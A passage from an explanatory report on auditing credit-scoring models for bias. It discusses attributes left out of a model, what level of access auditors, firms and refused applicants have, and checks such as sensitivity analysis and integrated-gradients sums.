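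A lender might avoid the finding by leaving the attribute out of the model. Cickovic and Serafino mention the Apple Card case of 2019, in which women appeared to receive lower credit limits than men with similar profiles, although gender was not an explicit input. Most attribution methods can't score a feature that isn't an input, and an auditor can't switch its value to test the model. The remaining check is to compare the model's outputs for similar applicants from different groups, which requires knowing each applicant's group. Data protection law restricts the use of this information for sensitive categories such as ethnicity. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July amendment added Article 4a to the AI Act, which provides a legal basis for using such data to detect bias.

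### Access to the model

Most of the direct checks in the table need only the model's outputs and suitable data. An auditor can switch an attribute, remove a tag or test new images without knowing whether the model is a forest or a neural network. Being able to run a model a few thousand times is therefore more useful to a regulator than a report of attributions from the provider. Bordt and colleagues caution that it is still unclear which legally relevant properties an examiner can establish through queries alone.

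An auditor who has the training data can retrain the model with shuffled copies, added noise or a suspected shortcut removed. She also needs the provider's training settings, such as the minimum leaf size, because the bias depends on them. If the provider supplies the trained trees and a record of which rows each was trained on, she can compute out-of-bag scores without retraining.

An auditor needs the model's weights and gradients to run randomisation tests and to compute integrated gradients independently. The auditor can then also check that the integrated-gradients scores sum to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline. This check reveals a careless calculation but not a badly chosen baseline.

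Firms often lack this access. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in which half of the respondents only partly understood the AI technologies they used, because other companies had supplied the models. Suppliers may refuse to explain how a model works or how they trained it. In such cases, American guidance lets banks rely more on sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs and observing how the output changes. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates is stricter and treats a supplied model that the firm doesn't fully understand as unfit for use.

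A refused applicant usually has the least access. Her explanation covers one decision, and she can't rerun the model with a different income or group. Bordt and colleagues mention that people could pool their decisions and explanations to look for inconsistencies. But the pool would contain only actual cases, which may not include two applicants who differ only in the protected attribute.
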